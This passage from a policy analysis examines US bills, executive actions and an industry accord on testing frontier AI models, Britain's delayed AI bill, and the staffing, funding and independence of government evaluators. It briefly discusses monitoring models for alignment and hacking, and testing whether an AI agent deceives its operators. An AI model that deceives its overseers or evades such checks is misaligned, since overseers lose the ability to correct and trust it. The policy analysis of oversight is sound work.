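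Critics objected within hours. The House Democrats' commission on AI said that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for productive talks. Ted Lieu, one of the commission's chairs, introduced his own AI Kill Switch Act the following month. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Nextgov that the three-year limit on state laws would turn a floor for state regulation into a federal ceiling. The Information Technology Industry Council praised other parts of the draft, such as its support for research and international standards.

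Critics mostly objected to what the draft would take away from the states and how little it would put in its place. Few people opposed giving CAISI a legal basis, but the sponsors put that measure in the same text, so its passage depended on the more contested provisions about the states.

### A statute for CAISI without authority over developers

Obernolte also sponsored a separate bill to put CAISI into law. House Science, the committee that oversees NIST, approved it unanimously on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill had no pre-emption clause, and the vote shows how much support a testing office could win without one.

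The text prepared for that vote, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would require the Commerce Secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST within 60 days. The center would measure risks to national and economic security, evaluate American and foreign systems, and help write standards. Within 180 days, it would have to publish a definition of the systems it covers, based on their characteristics and capabilities. This is more flexible than a computing threshold, but the definition would only guide the center's work and would create no new duty for developers whose models met it.

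A developer could sign a "voluntary agreement" for classified or unclassified testing, much as it can now. Adopting the center's standards would also be voluntary, though the center would have to check whether companies were adopting them and what was stopping the rest. The bill expressly gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority", so the hypothetical developer that refused a test three weeks before launch could still refuse.

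The bill would nonetheless change a few things inside government. The department would have to keep the center for five years, so a secretary could not close it on their own. The director would have a seat in any White House process on AI policy that involved several agencies, and could send findings directly to the National Security Council. The seat might give CAISI more influence over some decisions, but it would not have done so for the June export order, because the Commerce Department issued that order without an interagency review. The bill would allow the director to publish evaluations but not require it, so a president could still tell the center not to publish them.

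One confidentiality clause could make it harder to act on test results. Under it, no federal, state or local government could regulate a developer's related activities using information the developer gave the center. The clause has a reasonable purpose, since companies may share more if they know that doing so will not lead to a penalty. But suppose the center tests a volunteered model and finds that it can break into hospital networks. The bill leaves unclear whether that finding counts as information the developer provided. If it does, the Commerce Department could not base an export restriction on the finding, and a state attorney general could not use it to enforce a safety law. If the clause covers only the documents and files the developer handed over, officials could act on the finding. Either way, the center could probably still warn CISA, because helping a hospital fix its network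 does not regulate the developer.

The bill's "transfer study" comes closest to addressing the center's authority. The Secretary could examine whether to move the center to another agency of the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency. The wording is broad enough to include a move to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which can already restrict exports. The study would also include recommendations on what further authority and funding the center should have, and the Secretary would send it to the relevant congressional committees within 30 days of finishing it.

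But the Secretary "may" conduct the study and does not have to. There is also no deadline for starting it, so a Secretary who liked the center as it was could leave the study undone. Even if the study were done, Congress could ignore the answer. If lawmakers want an answer, they could replace "may" with "shall" and add a deadline.

The main disagreement at the committee's meeting was over funding. The bill authorizes $20 million a year, twice the maximum that Congress provided for 2026. Obernolte called the figure in his bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. The chairman, Brian Babin, promised to work on the amount before the bill went further.

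### The Senate bill and the end of the session

Republican senator Todd Young introduced the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act on February 26, 2026. According to a summary on congress.wiki, an unofficial site, the bill would create a Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, a group of outside participants to advise on the center's work, and a seven-year program of shared test facilities. Most of the testing and standards work would be voluntary. Like the House bill, the Senate bill would protect confidential information that companies provide.

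The Senate Commerce Committee had already approved an earlier version of Young's bill in July 2024, and the House Science Committee approved a similar CAISI bill that September. Neither reached a floor vote before the Congress ended, so their supporters had to start over. Even a bill that imposes no requirements on anyone can fail because congressional leaders give floor time to other legislation.

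| | Great American AI Act draft | House CAISI bill (H.R. 9363) | Future of AI Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by CAISI | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| New authority for CAISI | Licensing auditors | None over developers | None over developers |
| New duties for developers | Published frameworks, incident reports, audits | None | None |
| Last known step by December 2026 | Released for comment; sponsors wrote a narrower bill | Approved in committee | Introduced |

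In early December, none of the three was law. The draft had apparently never been introduced in its original form, H.R. 9363 had apparently not reached the House floor, and the Senate bill still seemed to be in committee. With less than a month left in the Congress, supporters could still attach one of them to a large bill that had to pass, such as the annual defense act, but otherwise all three would have to start again in January.

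### The order, the accord and the task force

While these bills were pending, the White House made three AI announcements in less than a week, with very different legal effects. On September 29 Trump signed an executive order on terminology and an accord with six companies, and on October 4 he created the Super Intelligence Force.

The executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged and exempts old rules, contracts and grants, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kratsios had 60 days, until November 28, to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. Trump also called on Congress to write the new term into law, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*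 (Basu, 2026).

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. As Mascellino describes it, the accord calls for four layers of control. Companies should monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure it does not hack into other systems. An internal team should check these controls work, and an outside auditor should check them again. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

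This structure would be sensible for a regulation, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirement, and the auditors currently report to the company's own board.

| Provision | Source | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Use the new term in official documents | September order | Duty, on federal agencies |
| Draft a definition within 60 days | September order | Task, for the science adviser |
| Write the term into statute | September order | Aim, for Congress |
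| Monitor models, hire an auditor, report to the board | Accord | Promise, with no legal penalty attached |
| Consider making the steps law later | Accord | Aim |
| Coordinate federal work on AI and consult outside groups | Task force announcement | Task, for its members |
| Keep the United States ahead in AI | Task force announcement | Aim |

The only binding duty in the table concerns vocabulary, and it falls on the government.

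The accord may bind companies slightly more than its text suggests, because the Federal Trade Commission could bring a deception case against a company that told its customers it followed the accord and then did not. A company could avoid such a case by publicly withdrawing from the accord.

The participants disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu. Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

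Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its task is to coordinate federal work and consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

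Without authority from Congress, a president cannot give a task force power over companies, but its members can use the powers of their own offices. The FTC can order companies to answer questions, the Pentagon can put conditions in its contracts, and the Treasury runs financial sanctions. If a developer broke its promise in the accord to hire an outside auditor, the task force could not fine it, but Ferguson could ask the FTC to issue a legal demand for information about its audits. Michael could raise the matter the next time the company wanted a defense contract. That could be effective, but each office could use its power only for the purposes Congress set, and the company would not know in advance which office would act.

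### Britain's promised bill

Britain's Labour Party made a more specific promise than the one in the American plan. In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, it promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. After Labour won, the government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its legislative program, that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". But the list of bills published with the speech did not include one on AI.

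Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, gave the details in November 2024. He said he would introduce a bill the following year to make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to make the AI Safety Institute, as UK AISI was then called, an independent body. The Guardian later reported that the planned bill was short and would have required companies to hand over their models to the institute for testing. This would have given Britain almost exactly the power that American evaluators lack.

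The bill did not appear in 2025. In February, The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and because they feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright. The government kept saying publicly that it was committed to legislation, so the first two reasons come mainly from unnamed sources, though they fit what ministers did.

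Copyright was another reason for the delay. In spring 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly amended an unrelated data bill to try to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. Ministers had to send the bill back several times before it passed, so they had good grounds to expect a similar fight over any AI bill. But adding copyright to a short bill on model testing made that fight certain and delayed a much less disputed measure.

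Lord Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, reintroduced his bill to create an AI regulator in March 2025, but bills from individual members rarely become law without government support. In November 2025, ministers proposed letting approved organizations test whether AI models can produce images of child sexual abuse. Testers could not do this without legal risk because making such images is a crime. The proposal would protect approved testers but would not require developers to give them access.

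In the meantime, UK AISI became one of the most capable evaluators in the world, but it still worked with whatever models companies chose to provide.

### Why commitments stall

Two explanations fit parts of this record. Leaders may prefer cooperation and never seriously want a compulsory power, or they may want one but fail to get it through the legislature.

Britain is the better test of the two, because a British government with a large majority can pass almost any bill it wants. Labour won a majority of more than 170 seats in the House of Commons. The Lords can delay most bills for about a year but not block them permanently, and by convention they do not reject a bill promised in the government's manifesto. Ministers could probably have passed the short testing bill in their first session. They chose to wait because they worried about investment and relations with Washington, so preference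 explains most of the British delay.

The American executive branch also seems to have chosen not to seek binding powers over frontier models, rather than asking Congress for them and failing. The White House recommended enforceable rules for synthetic DNA but partnership for frontier models in the same document. Its June 2026 order on voluntary testing rules out mandatory licensing, and in its September accord it asks companies to police themselves. In August, five Democratic senators demanded details of what they called the administration's "unpredictable approach" to oversight, according to Fortune (2026).

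Some of the administration's actions were more coercive than "cooperation" suggests. It cut off access to two Anthropic models for 18 days, and it asked companies to stop code-breaking research in terms that some reporters interpreted as an order. It may want to keep its discretion more than it wants to cooperate. A statute would give officials clearer powers, but it would also set deadlines, require written reasons and let courts review their decisions. The White House has little reason to ask for such a statute when it can get much of what it wants informally.

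Legislative obstruction explains more of what happened in Congress. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Bullock recalls, and Republicans were still divided over pre-emption a year later. Trump upset the negotiations again by issuing his testing order two days before the House draft came out. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that Republican senator Mike Rounds asked for "a few days" to put everything back together. Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that handles Young's bill, has objected even to voluntary guidance, calling it "something out of Orwell", according to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*.

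The CAISI bill's sponsors themselves wrote the clause disclaiming all authority, so obstruction cannot directly explain it. They may have included it because they expected a stronger bill to fail. Obernolte's record suggests this, because within a month of the committee vote he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would compel reports and create an emergency power to halt models. Other members wanted compulsion too, and IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* reports that Democratic senator Mark Warner introduced a bill for tests before deployment. So a modest bill is poor evidence of what its sponsor would prefer.

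The stronger proposals also stalled over pre-emption, which has little to do with testing. Many Republicans want federal law to replace state law, and many Democrats will accept that only if the federal rules are strong. Either side can therefore hold up a testing power that it might support in a separate bill. A short bill that dealt only with access to models would avoid this dispute, but members who want pre-emption would probably resist it because they would lose their best chance of getting pre-emption passed.

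The explanations should become easier to tell apart from January 2027, when Democrats are due to control both chambers. Cruz will no longer decide which bills his committee considers, and Maria Cantwell, who wants compulsory audits before release, is in line to replace him. Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto what they pass. If Congress passes a bipartisan bill to compel testing, he will have to say whether he wants that power.

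## Staff, money and independence of the evaluating agency

If Congress required every frontier developer to let the government test new models before release, the evaluating agency would still need people to run the tests, secure computers to run them on, and clearances for the classified parts. Without these, it could use its power only occasionally, and developers would soon notice how rarely it did so.

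### A testing duty without enough testers

CAISI has not published how long its evaluations take, so this example uses assumed figures. Five developers each release four models a year that the law covers. A full evaluation of each model takes 40 staff-weeks, for instance 20 people working for two weeks on hacking, biology, chemistry and the model's safeguards. Each evaluator works 44 weeks a year and spends half of them building new tests and briefing officials, which leaves 22 weeks for testing.

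Twenty evaluations then take 800 staff-weeks a year, so the agency needs about 37 evaluators. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. The evaluators alone would cost about $13 million a year, more than Congress gave CAISI for all its work in 2026.

Even 37 evaluators would be enough only if developers spaced their releases evenly. Suppose the statute allows three weeks for each evaluation, and the reluctant developer and two of its rivals all submit models on the same day. The three evaluations need 120 staff-weeks. The agency has 111 if all its evaluators drop their other work. If they don't, it has about 55, enough to finish one evaluation and start a second.

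OpenAI's blueprint would let the developers release the other two models untested. Congress could instead make the developers wait, but the models would still be untested, and the companies would lose sales because the government had hired too few people. That would give them a good argument for repealing the law.

The agency could save a lot of work by testing some models less thoroughly. If 15 of the 20 releases were modest updates that needed only eight staff-weeks each, the total would fall to 320 staff-weeks, which 15 evaluators could manage. The statute's definition of a new model may therefore matter as much as the budget. But a short check could miss a large jump in ability, like the one UK AISI found between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. CAISI's past pace of about two evaluations a month suggests that many of its tests took less than 40 staff-weeks.

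### Three evaluators compared

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal year 2026, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which House members asked for more. IFP and Transformer put the total at $15 million because they add half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that was spread over 2025 and 2026.

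UK AISI reported funding of £66 million (roughly $88 million) a year in 2025. Transformer describes this as almost six times CAISI's funding, while ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. The two estimates differ mostly in whether they count the loan.

| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million appropriated for 2026, plus about $5 million from a loan | £66 million a year (2025) | Part of the Commission's budget; about €9 million for outside technical help (2025 tender) |
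| Staff | Some of the 93 positions in NIST's AI program (2026) | More than three times CAISI's | More than 125 (2025), for all of the office's work |
| Computing | Partly borrowed from other agencies | Priority access to national supercomputers | Can demand access to a developer's model |
| Pay | Federal scales, with exceptions for a few senior scientists | Up to about £145,000 for technical staff (2025) | EU civil service scales |
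| Clearances | Needed for classified tests | Government vetting, stricter for classified work | Issued by each employee's home country |

The AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three, but only some of its staff work on frontier models, because the office also promotes AI research and helps enforce the rest of the AI Act. It has therefore sought outside contractors to help assess risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. UK AISI has many more people who can test a model, but it has no legal right to demand access to one.

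How much money CAISI needs depends more on how many models it tests, and how thoroughly, than on the size of the government, because testing a model costs about the same whatever that size. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on CAISI if it devoted the same share of government spending to AI evaluation as Britain does, but scaling by government spending makes this figure a poor guide to CAISI's needs.

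### Authorized money and real money

H.R. 9363, the bill to put CAISI into law, would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call. An authorization only permits funding, so the center could not hire anyone until Congress separately appropriated the money. Transformer traces the $20 million to a ceiling set by House appropriators.

The White House had asked for more than that. NIST's 2027 budget request included $27 million for CAISI, an increase of $16 million over a base of $11 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gave slightly higher figures in June, with an increase of $17 million to a total of $28 million. House rules generally let a member object to an appropriation above the authorized amount, although the House often waives them. A bill meant to strengthen CAISI could therefore give opponents a reason to hold the center's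 budget below the president's request.

Any funding increase would also have to compete with NIST's other work. Gates and Szakal report that House appropriators proposed $725.4 million for NIST's laboratory programs, 14% less than in 2026. In January, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In November, the center's budget was still $10 million a year.

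The extra $16 million NIST requested would add 34 positions, including five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive hacking. NIST expected hiring delays to reduce this to the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in the first year. Less than a quarter of the increase would go on salaries, and the rest would pay for expenses such as benefits, equipment and research contracts. CAISI would aim to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it, but it would publish none in either case if the White House's ban on publishing lasted.

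IFP lists other sources of money, such as a Commerce Department fund for one-time expenses and payments from agencies that want a model tested. These could pay for computers or a backlog of tests, but they are poorly suited to salaries, because a good researcher is unlikely to leave a secure job for one funded for only a year.

### An expanded center

The Federation of American Scientists proposal, which calls the larger center CAISI+, would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. The center would have 80 to 150 technical staff. At IFP's figure of $350,000 each, they would account for between a third and two-fifths of the running costs.

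Some tests require the model's weights, so the proposal includes a facility that is disconnected from outside networks and built to withstand attacks by foreign states. The facility might need only 128 to 512 advanced AI chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. If the government cannot build a secure enough facility, the center should not hold weights.

The center would start by borrowing classified computers from the Energy Department's laboratories. Within a year it would get special hiring powers and a direct line to the National Security Council. Over the next six months it would recruit most of its technical staff and begin building the secure facility. Congress would authorize it for five years, with an outside review after three. The proposal aimed for full capacity by early 2027, but by late 2026 Congress had funded nothing on that scale.

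IFP has a cheaper plan. It estimates that $26 million a year would pay for basic tests of new American and foreign models, and that $84 million would cover everything the AI Action Plan assigned to CAISI. It budgets computing at about 8% of staff and overhead costs, because running a finished model is much cheaper than training one. Khan also thinks expert staff and classified computing are harder to pay for than ordinary computing power. The Federation's higher estimate is more realistic if the center has to store model weights, but IFP's seems adequate if developers let evaluators work on the companies' own systems.

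Transformer described several options under discussion in July 2026. Congress could increase CAISI's budget severalfold, or write its current role into law so that a hostile administration could not easily abolish it. It could move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers had considered moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department, because Commerce's mission to promote economic growth could conflict with safety. Transformer expected no move soon, though Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thought a frightening incident could quickly change that.

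### Where to put the evaluators

| Home | Secrecy | Developers' trust | Technical staff | Enforcement experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Limited; needs other agencies' classified systems | High, because it cannot punish them | A small, well-regarded group of AI evaluators | Almost none |
| Energy Department | Strong | Fair; it already works with AI companies on supercomputing | Weapons scientists and computing experts | Some, mostly with its own contractors |
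| NSA | Strongest | Mixed | Expert hackers | Directing the operators of classified networks |
| New agency | Depends on what Congress funds | Unknown | None at first | None at first |

NIST's lack of regulatory power helps it, because developers may be less candid with an office that can fine them. Kratsios wants CAISI to stay close to NIST's traditional strengths. He told a House hearing that work on standards is "the focus that they should have", according to MeriTalk. That focus would suit companies that want common measurements, but it might make evaluating dangerous capabilities a secondary task.

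The Energy Department is the best agency to test AI models for nuclear knowledge, and probably for knowledge of other weapons when the tests need classified data. Its laboratories are less obviously suited to judging whether an AI agent deceives its operators. For that work, they would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists as CAISI.

The NSA knows more about hacking than any civilian agency, and the June executive order already relies on it. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) notes that the Treasury and CISA share the job of developing the benchmarks. But the NSA also exploits flaws in foreign systems, so it has a reason to withhold some of the flaws a model finds. Foreign customers might distrust a model that an American spy agency had examined, and the NSA could make very little of its work public.

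Congress could design a new agency for the task, with its own hiring rules and legal powers, but the agency would probably spend a year or more finding a head, an office and staff with security clearances. Jay Obernolte, the main sponsor of the CAISI bill, told the same hearing that it would be "unhealthy" for every administration to create a new agency. Yet his FRONTIER Act would create a new office and does not mention CAISI.

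No single agency is strong in every respect, so it makes sense to divide the work. CAISI could run most tests, the Energy Department could run those related to weapons, and a separate office with enforcement lawyers could issue orders. Similarly, in aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations, while the Federal Aviation Administration writes and enforces the rules. For AI, the law would have to let the testing agencies pass results quickly to the enforcement office, which the confidentiality clause in the CAISI bill might prevent.

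### Independence from politicians

The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director in April 2026. Transformer reports that the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic was part of the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

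The White House has since become more involved in the center's daily work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. In November, ABC News described the new reporting line as informal. Critics quoted by ABC feared that officials might soften findings to please the technology industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

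The FRONTIER Act would do little to protect the evaluators' independence. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security without Senate confirmation, although the Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries. The Constitution allows such appointments for officials who work under a confirmed superior. The bill sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal, so the Secretary could normally fire the Under Secretary at will.

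The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Under Secretary would write the rules, receive the reports and license the assessors. But only the Secretary could issue an emergency order. The Under Secretary would risk dismissal by pressing for an unwelcome order, but not by keeping quiet.

Congress would also have trouble noticing when the Secretary did nothing. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires the Secretary to tell Congress about every emergency order, but section 8 requires no notice when the Secretary decides against one. If a licensed assessor reported an imminent catastrophic risk and the Secretary ignored it, Congress might learn of it only from a leak or from a state attorney general who had chosen to receive such referrals. Requiring the Secretary to send Congress a short written explanation for each rejected referral would fix this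 and would take little work.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill creates the post of Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions and authorizes no money or special hiring powers for the office. The Under Secretary would still have to issue three sets of regulations within 180 days. By contrast, the Great American AI Act draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale.

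There is a good case for leaving the final decision with a politician. Test results cannot determine whether a small chance of disaster justifies suspending a model that hospitals use. That choice weighs some people's safety against other people's interests, and voters can punish a president who makes it badly but not an expert whose job is protected. The expert may also be too cautious, because a disaster would end the expert's career, while nobody would notice a useful product that never appeared.

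The case for insulating the agency from politics is strongest for its tests, because whether a model broke into a simulated network is a factual question, and the answer should not depend on who won an election. If people suspect that the White House edits results, a favorable report does little to help even the developer that earned it. An administration could also use biased tests to punish a company it dislikes, which is a realistic worry after Burns's removal.

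Congress can protect the tests while leaving the decision to an elected government. It could require evaluators to send their findings to the relevant committees and the decision-maker at the same time, and to publish a summary by a fixed date after a model's release. The decision-maker could then overrule the evaluators, but only openly and with written reasons.

These rules are more dependable than job protection for the agency's head. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not stop the president from firing the single director of a powerful consumer agency at will. A fixed term may not protect the head either. In August 2025, Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, who was less than two years into a four-year term, after a weak jobs report. The bureau still published its next report on the scheduled date.

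### Independence from industry

People who have worked at frontier laboratories know the most about testing frontier models. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at CAISI until he left in 2026, previously worked on alignment at OpenAI. Khan considers it almost unavoidable that staff will move between the agency and industry, and therefore wants rules on recusal and waiting periods before evaluators can return to industry. A federal criminal law already bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so a recruit with shares in a former employer has to sell them or not work on evaluating its models.

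Recusal leaves a small agency with fewer people to run each evaluation. In the earlier example, an evaluator barred from one developer's models would miss four of the year's 20 evaluations, and if a third of the team came from the same company, the agency could struggle to test that company's next model at all. A ban on recruits from industry would be worse, because the agency would lose its best candidates. The agency would do better to hire from several companies and have someone with no ties to the developer sign each report.

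Higher pay also draws staff back to industry. Most of the scientists in NIST's request would earn $143,913 or $169,279, and IFP's estimate assumes an average salary of about $195,000. Leading laboratories can pay several times that. OpenAI's blueprint would give CAISI the flexible hiring powers that the Commerce Department used for its semiconductor program, but Khan points out that these speed up hiring without closing the pay gap. An evaluator who hopes for a better-paid job in industry has a reason not to antagonize a future employer. A one-year waiting period before taking such a job would weaken that incentive but also deter some applicants.

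Developers could pay for the agency through fees. If five companies split IFP's $84 million equally, each would owe about $17 million a year, less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Fees would give evaluators a steadier income than annual appropriations, as long as Congress let the agency spend the money. The FRONTIER Act, however, allows fees only to cover the cost of registering developers.

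Fees threaten the agency's independence if companies can bargain over them. The Food and Drug Administration negotiates its drug review fees with industry every five years, and the deals include targets for how fast it reviews applications. With only five companies paying, the AI industry would have even more influence. Congress could avoid this by setting the fee in the statute and charging it regardless of the test results. Both IFP and the Federation of American Scientists suggest extra funding from a foundation that would collect donations for NIST. That would be riskier, because a donor who disliked a report could stop giving.

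Evaluators depend on developers for more than money. As long as testing is voluntary, a company can respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model, and evaluators know this when they write. A legal right of access would remove most of that pressure. Evaluators would still need the company's engineers to explain how to get the best performance from a model, and they may increasingly use the developers' own AI systems to run and grade tests. Evaluators can check the grading by hand or with a rival developer's model.

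Developers may have their most lasting influence through the tests. Khan's worry about standards that industry helps to write applies especially to measures of how much AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI rely on data from the companies for these measures. A benchmark that measures only fully automated research, for example, could give a score of zero to a model that doubles the speed of human researchers. CAISI needs enough of its own scientists to notice such a gap and write a better test.
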